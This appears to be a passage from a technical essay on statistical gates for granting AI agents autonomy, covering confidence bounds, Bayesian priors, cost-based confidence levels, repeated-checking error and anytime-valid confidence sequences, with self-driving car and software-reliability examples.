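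Both tests have 500 trials, so sample size alone doesn't explain the contrast. An agent that succeeds at the required rate would fail 75 times in the 85% test and 5 times in the 99% test. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report on self-driving cars, Kalra and Paddock use a normal approximation when they expect more than 30 failures and point to an exact interval for smaller counts. That threshold is slightly lower than the 40 failures recommended for teaching the Wald interval.

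Some error remains even with more than 30 failures. In one example, cars drive about 5 billion miles to show at 95% confidence that their fatality rate is below that of human drivers. Under the Wald calculation, the cars pass if they cause 43 deaths or fewer, where human drivers would cause about 54. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would then pass about 7% of the time, more than the 5% that 95% confidence allows. This error is tolerable for planning a test, though the exact calculation is no harder.

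### What a clean record can show about rare failures

A required success rate of 95% may suit an agent that sorts email. For deleting a production database or sending a large payment, an operator might want a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Showing this with 95% confidence requires 2,995 clean trials under Clopper–Pearson, 2,703 under Wilson, 2,643 under the moment-matched bound and 1,920 under Jeffreys. The Jeffreys test is the shortest but has the highest false-approval rate, 15%. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each action, the Clopper–Pearson test takes about 100 hours. For a required failure rate of 1 in 10,000, it would take about 1,000 hours.

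Such tests are practical when each trial takes almost no time or effort. *Energy-preserving Bayesian model reduction* (Galvão da Mata and Guo, 2026) uses the same bound to check simplified models of physical systems. The method draws models at random from a posterior and tests, with a small matrix calculation, whether each one is guaranteed to stay bounded. About 3,000 draws without a failure establish at 95% confidence that at least 99.9% of the posterior passes. Unlike an agent's reviewed actions, these draws are independent, come from exactly the distribution being tested, and need no human judgment.

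Under a uniform prior, an agent that has completed 3,000 trials without a failure has only about an even chance of completing the next 3,000 without one. In general, after n clean trials, the probability that the next n are also clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the equivalent result for continuous operation. If a program has run for a time t without failing, an observer with no prior knowledge should expect an even chance that it will run for another t before its first failure. An agent that passes 3,000 trials and then takes 1,000 actions a day therefore has about an even chance of failing within three days. A misfiled email would matter little, but if the failure could be irreversible, an operator may want far better odds than a test of this length can provide.

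Littlewood and Strigini were writing about aircraft software, which is usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By their rule, an observer must see a billion hours of failure-free operation to conclude that the median time to failure is a billion hours. Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. On average, the first failure would take more than a million years to appear with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

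Butler and Finelli describe an exception: if a system receives new inputs rarely and each test takes a fraction of a second, testers can run through a lifetime of inputs quickly. At one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. They dismissed this case because flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second and slower systems usually take longer to process each one. An agent that makes a few critical decisions a day, and that the operator can run many times in parallel, is closer to this exception than an autopilot is.

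Two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The remaining doubts are whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks each result as right or wrong can be trusted. These doubts are minor compared with the statistical uncertainty after a thousand simulated trials, but after a hundred million they are the main uncertainty, and further trials do not reduce them.

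They also explained that their earlier paper had meant only that each claim, at each confidence level, requires a certain amount of failure-free operation, and that readers should judge whether they could achieve it. They rejected the common reading that testing can never support a claim better than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all. This seems the right approach for a gate, because an operator can calculate the required amount of operation first and refuse to grant autonomy based on a record that could never have been long enough.

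### The case of self-driving cars

Kalra and Paddock treat each mile driven by a self-driving car as a trial and apply the Clopper–Pearson formula for zero failures. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that its fatality rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night.

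For reported injuries, which are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough. These distances are minimums because they assume that none of the events being counted occurs. One death would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million, using the exact calculation. A test with an 80% chance of showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, if it really is, would take 11 billion miles.

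*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* sets a stricter target, a thousand times safer than a human driver, and calculates that demonstrating it would require 30 billion miles of driving.

At the target rate, one fatal error is expected over that distance, so driving it without a death would give only about 63% confidence. Reaching 95% would take 90 billion miles without a death. The 2017 paper concludes that validating safety by miles driven is infeasible and proposes a formal model of safe driving instead.

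The required distances now look more attainable. *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for verifying the safety of autonomous vehicles, contrasted the 20 million miles that Waymo then claimed with the 275 million in the RAND report. By September 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million driverless miles, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. That total alone doesn't settle the question of fatalities, because the 275 million miles must be free of deaths and driven by a system that stays the same.

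The evidence is already strong for common events such as crashes. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's own comparison with human drivers. An independent study covered by TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. With about 64 crashes, the two methods give similar 95% upper limits, 1.54 crashes per million miles under Wald and 1.58 under the exact method, both far below the human rate. The same fleet can still have an inconclusive record on deaths, just as an agent with a convincing record on small errors can have an inconclusive one on disasters.

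One reply to the RAND report is that engineers rarely start from ignorance. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for a single prior belief, such as 90% confidence that the cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers. They then assume the least favourable prior that fits this belief. After a clean record, that prior puts 90% of its probability exactly at the engineering goal ε and the other 10% just above the failure rate q that the operator tolerates. With θ for the initial confidence, the probability that the system is good enough is then

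θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ ].

Confidence reaches 95% after 69 million fatality-free miles if the initial confidence θ is 0.9, and after 476 million if θ is 0.1. For an agent with a tolerated failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and a goal of 1 in 100,000, the same formula gives about 755 failure-free trials if initial confidence is strong and about 5,200 if it is weak, a larger difference than the choice of bound ever made.

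The saving is justified only if the initial belief is. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this belief could come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They acknowledge that nobody can yet prove the learned parts of the system correct. An operator who limits an agent to reversible actions through ordinary, checkable code has some basis for such a belief, and much more than an operator who only trusts the model's developer.

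A further difficulty, which *Certified Control* points out, is that changing the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) makes the same objection to the RAND calculation and notes that updates may arrive weekly. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old evidence still counts. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million clean miles. If the engineers are 99% sure that the new version is no worse, it needs about 19 million clean miles of its own, but if they are only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. At 50 reviewed actions a day, an agent takes 60 days to complete 2,995 trials, and its developer may well replace the underlying model before then.

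## How much do the prior and the confidence level matter?

An operator who has already watched an agent do similar work may want to use that experience, which a Bayesian gate includes through the prior. With few trials, the choice of prior can change the length of the test more than the choice of formula for the bound does.

### Priors as imaginary trials

A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior is equivalent to adding *a* imaginary successes and *b* imaginary failures to the data. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound corresponds to a Beta(0, 1) prior, which adds one failure and no successes. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), adds one of each.

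When b is 1 and every trial succeeds, the lower bound is α^(1/(a + n)), so each success added to the prior replaces one real trial. For a required rate of 95% at 95% confidence, a + n has to be at least 59. Beta(19, 1) therefore needs only 40 real trials, compared with 58 under the uniform prior. An operator gets Beta(19, 1) by starting from the uniform prior and counting 18 successful trials on a similar task as trials of the new one.

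| Prior | Clean trials needed | Chance that an agent at exactly 95% passes |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(0, 1), Clopper–Pearson | 59 | 4.8% |
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 58 | 5.1% |
| Beta(½, ½), Jeffreys | 38 | 14% |
| Beta(⅓, ⅓) | 29 | 23% |
| Beta(9½, ½) | 29 | 23% |
| Beta(19, 1) | 40 | 13% |
| Beta(38, 2) | 54 | 6.3% |

The last three priors all have a mean of 95%. The one with the most imaginary trials requires the longest test because it includes two imaginary failures, which the clean record has to outweigh. A prior with little weight is therefore not necessarily cautious. The gate is much more lenient with half an imaginary failure than with a whole one.

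### When borrowing is justified

Beta(19, 1) is the right prior if the agent's success rates on tasks of this kind average 95%, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. In such a population, 38% of all tasks fall short of the required rate, and 4.8% of the tasks that pass the 40-trial test fall short of it. If the new task instead comes from a population in which every success rate is equally common, 12% of the tasks that pass fall short.

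A Beta prior gives the borrowed trials the same weight even if the new trials show that the old task was a poor guide. If the agent succeeds in only 15 of 20 new trials, the posterior mean is 85% under Beta(19, 1), compared with 73% under the uniform prior. In *A Case for Robust Bayesian Priors with Applications to Clinical Trials*, Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi (2009) call this kind of analysis blind to conflict between the prior and the data, and recommend priors whose influence fades when the two disagree.

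Mixing the two priors, with a probability of one half on each, is a simple way to get some of that protection. After 15 successes in 20 trials, the probability of the borrowed prior drops to 24%. After a clean record it rises, so the mixture needs only 42 clean trials, two more than Beta(19, 1) alone. The mixture protects against an agent with a visibly bad record, but offers little protection against one that falls slightly short and gets lucky.

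A longer borrowed record can even be worse than a shorter one. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles a new version of a self-driving car must drive, and found that beyond a certain point, more clean miles by the old version increase the requirement. An extremely long clean record suggests that the old version almost never fails. If the new version is unsafe, the most likely explanation is then that it is worse than the old one, which the engineers had considered possible but unlikely.

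### The dispute over clean records

Statisticians often choose a "noninformative" prior, which is supposed to let the data determine the result. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues that no such prior exists when the event of interest has never occurred. Its example is a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The 95% upper limit on the risk is 1.8% under the uniform prior, but under a Beta(*a*, *a*) prior it approaches zero as *a* does.

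They recommend basing the prior on real knowledge instead. The old contrast agent caused a reaction in 0.15% of patients, so they use that as the prior mean and assume a 95% probability that the new risk is below 0.75%. The Beta distribution that fits these two judgments is equivalent to 0.042 reactions in 28 imaginary patients. After the 167 clean cases, the upper limit is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the limit under the uniform prior.

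That result depends heavily on the fitted curve. With only 0.042 imaginary reactions, the prior puts about 66% of its probability on risks below one in a million, which a doctor who supplied the two judgments may not have intended. Weak evidence also changes the estimate a lot. A drug as risky as the old one would have a 78% chance of causing no reaction in 167 patients, yet seeing none lowers the mean risk from 0.15% to 0.022%. An operator who fits a Beta prior to an expert's opinion should therefore check how much probability it puts on very small failure rates.

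The uniform prior also has defenders. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2008), in *A Comparison of Bayes–Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*, criticized priors with a or b below 1, using examples in which the prior influences the posterior too much. They showed in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009) that, of the common noninformative priors, only the uniform prior and one due to Zellner agree with the rule of three. Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, defended the uniform prior for trials with more than two outcomes against a newer "objective" prior that proved inadequate when some counts were zero.

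Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, argues that the uniform prior is too informative about rare events. After one failure in a long record, it puts 74% of the posterior above the observed failure rate. Kerman proposes Beta(⅓, ⅓), which splits the posterior almost evenly around the observed rate whenever the record contains at least one success and one failure. A record with no failures doesn't meet that condition. A gate using this prior would also be lenient, because an agent whose true success rate is exactly the required 95% would pass nearly a quarter of the time.

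Winkler and colleagues also object that the uniform prior gives a probability of one half to failure rates above 50%, which nobody would believe of a contrast agent or a carefully built AI agent. This flaw hardly affects a gate, because 20 clean trials reduce that probability to about one in two million. The shape of the prior at low failure rates matters far more. An operator without good evidence about those rates has reason to keep at least one whole imaginary failure, as the uniform prior and Clopper–Pearson both do.

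### Results over a set of priors

When no single prior is convincing, an operator can try a set of priors and see how much the answer varies. One natural set contains every Beta prior worth exactly one imaginary trial, from Beta(0, 1) through the Jeffreys prior to Beta(1, 0). Within this set, Beta(0, 1) always gives the lowest posterior quantile, which equals the Clopper–Pearson lower bound. An operator can therefore justify that bound without appealing to repeated sampling, as the result of using the most pessimistic Beta prior worth one trial.

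*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models that read hazard statements for chemicals from official web pages. It builds on *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) and reports the range of posterior mean failure rates over many priors. The best model had no failures in 20 runs on simple pages, which gave a range of 0.1% to 7.6%, and none in 70 runs on harder pages, which gave 0.03% to 2.6%. These ranges reflect only differences among the priors, not sampling variation.

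The method also uses results from each kind of page to estimate the failure rate on the other. The weakest model had no failures in its 20 runs on simple pages either, but its range there extends to 13.7% because it failed 30 of 70 runs on the harder ones. This seems better than fixing a favourable prior in advance, since poor results on a related task count against the agent. However, the runs repeated only nine substances, and Tunctürk and colleagues warn that the true ranges are probably wider.

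A much larger set includes priors of any shape that agree with a few stated beliefs. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, find the worst prior in such a set. In one example, an assessor wants a probability of about 99% that a program will handle its next 46 demands without failure. This takes 4,602 failure-free demands under a uniform prior, and 46,861 under the worst prior that assigns the same probabilities as the uniform one to three ranges of failure rate: below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. Much of the reassurance from the uniform prior therefore comes from its smooth shape, for which the assessor may have no evidence.

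The worst prior depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior chosen to give the worst confidence in a limit may give too favourable an estimate of the average failure rate or the chance of surviving a mission.

*Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) suggests asking experts only whether certain borderline priors are plausible, which is simpler than asking them to draw a complete distribution. For a gate with 40 clean trials and priors of the form Beta(a, 1), the borderline is a = 19, so the operator can ask whether the existing evidence is worth 19 successes.

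### The bound and the probability give the same rule

A gate that uses a posterior quantile doesn't have to calculate the quantile. Let F(x) be the posterior probability that the success rate is below x, and let L be the lower bound, so that F(L) = α. Because F rises continuously from 0 to 1, L is at or above the required rate r exactly when F(L) is at or above F(r). The condition L ≥ r is therefore the same as

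F(r) ≤ α, or P(p ≥ r | record) ≥ 1 − α.

In words, the bound clears the required rate exactly when the posterior probability of meeting that rate is at least the confidence level. With SciPy and a uniform prior, the whole gate is one comparison:

`beta.sf(0.95, s + 1, f + 1) >= 0.95`

The gate opens when the posterior probability that the agent's success rate exceeds the required 95% is at least the confidence level, also 95%. This probability is 66% for 20 successes in 20 trials and 75% for 97 in 100, so the gate stays closed in both cases. The moment-matched normal bound opens the gate after 51 trials without a failure, when the exact probability is only 93.1%. The exact calculation uses no normal approximation, and the operator can see from the result how close the agent is to approval. According to Kerman, early drug trials often use rules of this form to decide whether to continue, and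 the choice of prior can affect these rules too.

### Choosing α from costs

Once the gate works with a probability, the operator can derive the confidence level from costs. Let C be the cost of approving an agent that falls short, and K the cost of needlessly supervising one that meets the required rate. If the posterior probability of falling short is π, approval has an expected cost of πC and continued supervision has an expected cost of (1 − π)K. Approval is the cheaper choice when

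π ≤ K/(C + K).

The right-hand side is α, so a 95% confidence level is appropriate when a false approval is 19 times as bad as needless supervision, and a 99% level when it is 99 times as bad.

| Cost of a false approval, relative to needless supervision | α | Clean trials needed, required rate 95%, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 20% | 31 |
| 19 times | 5% | 58 |
| 99 times | 1% | 89 |
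| 999 times | 0.1% | 134 |

Each tenfold increase in the relative loss adds about 45 clean trials, so a rough estimate of the losses is often good enough. Raising the required rate has a larger effect. At 95% confidence, raising that rate from 95% to 99% increases the trials needed from 58 to 298.

The derivation assumes that every false approval is equally harmful, whether the agent's true rate is 94.9% or 50%. It also assumes that a decision to supervise is final. In practice the operator can usually reassess the agent after a few more trials, so needless supervision wastes only the reviews done until then, which is a reason to use a smaller α.

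### When the average is enough

Suppose instead that each failure does the same amount of harm, h, and that a review costs c and catches every failure. For an agent with failure rate q, autonomous action costs hq per action on average. The operator doesn't know q, but the expected value of hq is h times the expected value of q, so the posterior mean is all the gate needs. It should allow autonomous action when

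(b + f)/(a + b + n) < c/h.

After 20 clean trials under a uniform prior, the mean failure rate is 1/22, or 4.5%. If a failure costs 20 times as much as a review, the break-even failure rate c/h is 5%, so the agent should already be working alone. A gate that requires 95% confidence in a 95% success rate would keep it under review for another 38 clean trials.

The same posterior gives a 34% chance that the agent's failure rate is above 5%. The mean failure rate already includes that chance, so it isn't an additional reason for delay if the harms from separate failures add up. The rate averages 9.3% if it is above 5% and 2.1% if it is below, and the lower rates are likely enough to offset the higher ones.

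The posterior mean is also the right number to use in further calculations. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. If the test's false-positive rate is set to the upper limit from the rule of three, the probability that the baby has the disorder is 1.8%. With the posterior mean, from a prior based on expert advice, it is 5.3%. Using the upper limit is not cautious for the baby, because it makes the illness look less likely.

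The prior matters even more when relying on the mean. After 20 clean trials, the mean failure rate is 4.5% under the uniform prior, 2.4% under Jeffreys and 1.6% under Beta(⅓, ⅓). After a long run of n clean trials, the mean is about b/n, where b is the number of imaginary failures in the prior, so halving b roughly halves the expected harm.

The uniform prior also exaggerates the failure rate of very good agents. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-Agent*, a system that tracks the reliability of an AI agent's reusable skills, derive the condition under which its posterior mean has a smaller average squared error than the observed rate:

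p(1 − p) ≥ n/(8n + 4).

With 20 trials, this holds only for true success rates between about 14% and 86%. For an agent that fails 1% of the time, the posterior mean failure rate after 20 trials averages 5.5%. This overestimate delays approval, so the error is on the cautious side.

### Severe and irreversible harm

The mean is no longer enough when many failures together do more harm than the same failures would separately. Suppose an operator can absorb 50 failures in 1,000 actions, but more would bankrupt the business. After 20 clean trials, the expected number of failures is 45, but the chance of exceeding 50 is roughly one in three. All 1,000 actions share the same unknown failure rate, so an agent with a high rate keeps it throughout. A posterior quantile suits this operator because the tolerated loss sets the required rate and the tolerated chance of ruin sets α.

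After n clean trials, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of three on the average number of failures in the next n. It is often misread as a limit on the actual count, which varies even when the failure rate is known. Tuyl and colleagues pointed out the difference in 2009 and suggested a rule of four for the count. Under a uniform prior and a long record, the chance of more than three failures in the next n trials is about 6%, and the chance of more than four is about 3%.

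If a single failure is unacceptable, such as deleting the only copy of a database, the operator needs the probability that the next m actions all succeed, which neither the mean nor a bound on the success rate gives directly. Under a uniform prior, this probability is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) after n clean trials. An agent that has passed the 58-trial test has a 5.6% chance of completing 1,000 actions without a failure. For a 99% chance, the clean record has to be about 99 times as long as the planned deployment, or 99,000 trials for 1,000 actions. Salako and Muhammad's example has the same proportion, with 4,602 demands for the next 46, and their worst-case prior makes the required record ten times as long.

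Irreversible harm also prevents the operator from learning by experience. A gate can correct a mistaken approval after a few misfiled emails, but after an irreversible failure the correction comes too late. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) describes the same difficulty for robots that have only catastrophe-free runs on record. Each such run increases confidence, so the paper calls for the most pessimistic prior consistent with what the engineers can justify, such as 90% confidence that the chance of catastrophe is below one in 1,000.

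## What happens when the gate is checked again and again?

A live gate usually recalculates its bound after every action and opens the first time the bound exceeds the required rate. The error rates given so far apply to a single check after a number of trials fixed in advance. Repeated checks give an agent more chances to pass by luck.

Suppose a Clopper–Pearson gate requires a 95% success rate at 95% confidence, and an agent's true success rate is exactly 95%. The agent passes at trial 59 if it hasn't failed. If it has failed once by then, it passes at trial 93 as long as it doesn't fail again, and with two failures it can still pass at trial 124. Checking between these trials doesn't let any more agents pass. From trial 59 to trial 92, for example, the gate allows no failures, and an agent with no failures already passed at trial 59.

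| Trial | Failures allowed | Chance that a 95% agent has passed by then | Chance that a 94% agent has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| 93 | 1 | 7.5% | 3.8% |
| 124 | 2 | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| 153 | 3 | 10.6% | 5.0% |
| 181 | 4 | 11.7% | 5.3% |

To pass for the first time at trial 93, the agent must fail exactly once, and within the first 59 trials, because an agent with no failures by then would already have been approved. The probability of this is 59 · 0.05 · 0.95⁹², or 2.6%, which raises the total probability of approval from 4.8% to 7.5%.

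For the 95% agent, the total chance of having passed keeps growing towards 100% because, by the law of the iterated logarithm, the number of failures eventually falls below its expected value by more than any fixed number of standard errors. For an agent below the required rate, the total levels off, and for a 90% agent it barely moves from 0.2%. Repeated checking therefore mostly lets through agents that fall slightly short. It also adds to the error of a poor bound. With the moment-matched normal bound, the 95% agent has a 15% chance of having passed by trial 143.

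This problem is well known in website testing. *How Not To Run an A/B Test* (Miller, 2010) considers a new logo that makes no difference to a page with a 50% conversion rate. Checking for 5% significance after each of 150 observations gives a false positive 26.1% of the time. In a simulation in *repeated tests how bad can it be* (Downey, 2011), the false positive rate reaches 85% after 10,000 trials. The gate's error rate grows more slowly because the gate cannot make an error before trial 59 and tests in only one direction.

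### Planned checks

The simplest remedy is a fixed test plan with one attempt, for example 124 trials with at most two failures. The operator may watch the record but may not approve the agent early or extend the test. Miller asks for "near-religious discipline" in following this rule. Stopping at the third failure is harmless because the agent can no longer pass.

An operator who wants earlier decisions can plan several checks and divide α among them. With three checks at α/3 each, the total chance of a false approval is at most α, because the chance of at least one error never exceeds the sum of the chances of each. An agent then needs 80 clean trials to pass the first check instead of 59.

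Equal division is stricter than necessary. The checks share most of their data, so a lucky record tends to pass several of them at once, and the real total for the 95% agent is only 3.3%. When the three checks are calculated jointly, as in the table above, the first can take place at trial 72, with a total of 4.9%. Miller's table of corrected levels also shows that equal division is too strict, since ten early looks require a reported significance of 1.0%, about twice what equal division would give.

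The permitted error α can also be divided among an unlimited number of checks. Enwerem, Kemal and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Informed Hybrid Control with Almost-Sure Target-Set Convergence*, choose a robot's actions from simulated outcomes and want a bound that holds for any number of simulations. They give sample size n a share of 1/(n(n + 1)) of the permitted error, and these shares add up to 1. With this rule, an agent would need 278 clean trials to pass the gate. The first 19 trials use up 95% of α, even though no agent could pass that early.

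It is better to divide α by number of failures, because the agent gets a new chance to pass only when the gate allows another failure. The operator can assign α/2 to a clean record, α/6 to a record with one failure, α/12 to one with two, and so on. A clean record then needs only 72 trials to pass, and the operator can check as often and for as long as they like.

### A bound that holds at every moment

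The general tool is a confidence sequence, which gives a new interval after every trial. With probability at least 1 − α, all of the intervals contain the true value. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) trace the idea to Darling and Robbins in 1967 and its ingredients to Ville and Wald. The guarantee holds however the operator decides when to stop, even if they have no rule.

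A gate of this kind can be built from a likelihood ratio. Let r be the required rate and q some higher rate. After s successes and f failures, the ratio of the record's probability under q to its probability under r is

(q/r)ˢ · ((1 − q)/(1 − r))ᶠ.

Each success multiplies the ratio by q/r, which is more than 1, and each failure multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − r), which is less than 1. If the agent's true rate is p, the next trial multiplies it on average by

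p · q/r + (1 − p)(1 − q)/(1 − r).

This equals 1 when p = r and is smaller when p is below r. If an agent doesn't exceed the required rate, the ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and plays a fair or losing game. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) develop much of modern sequential statistics from this betting interpretation in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*.

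Suppose the gambler stops when their wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 at 95% confidence. Their average wealth cannot exceed 1. If the chance of reaching 20 were more than 5%, those wins alone would push the average above 1. So the chance of reaching 1/α is at most α, however long the game lasts. This is Ville's inequality. It means a gate that opens when the ratio reaches 20 falsely approves at most 5% of the time.

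Choosing q means guessing how good the agent is. With q = 100%, a clean record reaches 20 at trial 59, exactly as with Clopper–Pearson, but the first failure multiplies the ratio by zero, so the agent can never pass. With q = 99%, a clean record needs 73 trials and a record with one failure needs 113. But if the agent's true rate were 97%, the ratio would tend to shrink over many trials, because each failure divides it by five and each success raises it by only 4%. The agent would probably never pass, although it exceeds the required rate.

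Averaging the ratio over all rates from r to 100% avoids having to guess:

M = 1/(1 − r) · ∫ (q/r)ˢ ((1 − q)/(1 − r))ᶠ dq, with q running from r to 1.

An average of fair games is still fair, so Ville's inequality applies to M as well. For a clean record the integral is easy:

M = (1 − rⁿ⁺¹) / [ (n + 1)(1 − r)rⁿ ].

With r = 0.95, M is 19.5 after 87 trials and 20.3 after 88, so the gate opens at trial 88. For other records, M is the posterior probability of a rate above r under a uniform prior, divided by 1 − r times the posterior density at r. In SciPy the gate is again one comparison:

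`beta.sf(r, s+1, f+1) / ((1-r) * beta.pdf(r, s+1, f+1)) >= 20`

The table compares the options at 95% confidence. The last two columns give the chance that an agent has passed the gate by the last trial count listed.

| Gate | Trials needed with 0, 1 and 2 failures | 95% agent | 99% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check at the end | 124, whatever the record | 5.0% | 87% |
| Clopper–Pearson, checked continually | 59, 93, 124 | 9.3% | 90% |
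| Three checks at α/3 | 80, 119, 153 | 3.3% | 83% |
| Three checks, calculated jointly | 72, 109, 142 | 4.9% | 86% |
| α divided over failure counts, no end | 72, 135, 187 | 3.0% | 78% |
| Average likelihood ratio, no end | 88, 134, 174 | 1.9% | 78% |

Three jointly calculated checks look best for most operators. They pass nearly as many good agents as the single check, and almost half of the 99% agents pass after only 72 trials. The two gates with no fixed end suit an operator who can't say in advance how long the review will last.

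To report a lower bound instead of a decision, the operator finds the lowest rate r for which M is still below 20. There is no closed formula for r, but the operator can find it by repeatedly halving the search interval. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) inverts a binomial likelihood-ratio test in the same way. After 20 successes in 20 trials, the bound is 0.801, compared with 0.861 for Clopper–Pearson.

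Howard and colleagues report that an interval that is valid at every moment can be less than twice as wide as the usual one, but this depends on the formula used. Their simplest explicit formula, rescaled for outcomes of 0 and 1, would require about 1,570 clean trials here, because it ignores how little outcomes vary when the success rate is near 1. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a formula of this type to decide, after each sampled answer, whether a model's rate of violations is acceptable. As printed, the formula also gives an interval that is slightly too narrow. If the true rate is one half, the observed rate will eventually fall outside it.

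### Approval that never lapses

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) applies the betting method to systems of several AI agents. Its motivating case is a team that watches a reliability dashboard and ships when the number looks good enough. After each mission, the test multiplies its running total by 1 + λ(y − p₀), where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, p₀ is the required rate and λ is the size of the bet. With the right λ, this factor equals the likelihood ratio for a chosen q. In the paper's simulations, a bad bet delayed certification but didn't make it less reliable. The average time to certification ranged from 14.6 missions with a good bet to 403.9 with a bad one, while the rate of false certificates stayed below 5% throughout.

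The guarantee covers the event that the total ever reaches 1/α, so later failures don't cancel a certificate. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked that their software keeps a system certified through 340 consecutive failures. This is statistically correct, but no operator would leave such an agent unsupervised. A gate built this way therefore needs a separate test for withdrawing autonomy, with its own share of the allowed error. That test should also be valid at every check, because a gate that keeps checking an ordinary bound on the failure rate will eventually withdraw autonomy from an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit.

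### Sequential tests of robots and language models

Robot researchers have a strong reason to stop early, because someone has to reset the scene after every trial. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, 2025) compare two control policies by dividing α equally across a maximum number of trials, then calculating exactly which results may end the comparison at each step. When they instead ran Barnard's test, a standard fixed-sample method, after every trial, its false-positive rate exceeded the permitted 5%.

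In a towel-folding task with success rates of 56% and 92%, Snyder and colleagues' method needed 19 trials per policy when they planned for at most 50, and 23 when they planned for at most 500. A simulated stacking task, with observed success rates of 0% and 3%, again shows that a normal approximation performs poorly near the ends of the range. A sequential method that assumes normality took 417 trials, a method valid for any number of trials took 329, and the exact calculation took 225. When the policies were closely matched, the method valid for any number of trials was noticeably less likely to reach a decision, and Snyder and colleagues consider that guarantee unnecessary when the budget is finite. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports savings of 25% to 35% from sequential robot evaluation.

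*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds a confidence sequence for a model's benchmark score, so the evaluator can stop after any question. The method predicts the new model's answers from earlier models' results, and its guarantee holds even if the predictions are poor.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes software that stops an evaluation once a Bayesian credible interval is narrower than a width the user chooses. In nine settings with a width of five percentage points, this removed 57% to 97% of about 2,000 planned trials, and the scores differed from the full run by 0.006 on average. Stopping when an estimate is precise is less risky than stopping when it is favourable, but agreement between average scores doesn't establish how often a gate with a fixed threshold would err. When measured success falls below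 1%, the software treats the interval as five times as wide, so that a rare dangerous capability has more time to appear. A safety gate needs the same caution when success is near 100% and failures are rare, which an operator could get by recording failures as the outcome to count.

### Does the stopping rule matter to a Bayesian?

Many Bayesians would say that none of these corrections is necessary. The probability of a record is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ whether the operator planned to stop at trial 59 or stopped because the bound looked good, so the posterior is the same in both cases. Miller recommends Bayesian designs because the experimenter can stop at any time and still make "perfectly valid inferences".

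A posterior-quantile gate opens only when the posterior probability that the agent falls short is at most 5%. So if the true rates of the tested agents are distributed as the prior assumes, at most 5% of the approved agents fall short, however often the operator checks.

The protection depends on how well the prior matches the agents. With a uniform prior, an agent with a true rate of exactly 95% has a 9.7% chance of having passed by trial 123. Such agents are rare under that prior, which puts only 5% of agents between 90% and 95%, but developers who tune an agent until it nearly meets the requirement will produce many of them. Suppose 90% of candidates have a true rate of 94% and 10% have a rate of 99%. By trial 123, 32% of the approved agents fall short of the requirement. A single check at trial 58 would have given 31%, so in this example nearly all of the error comes from the wrong prior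 rather than from repeated checking.

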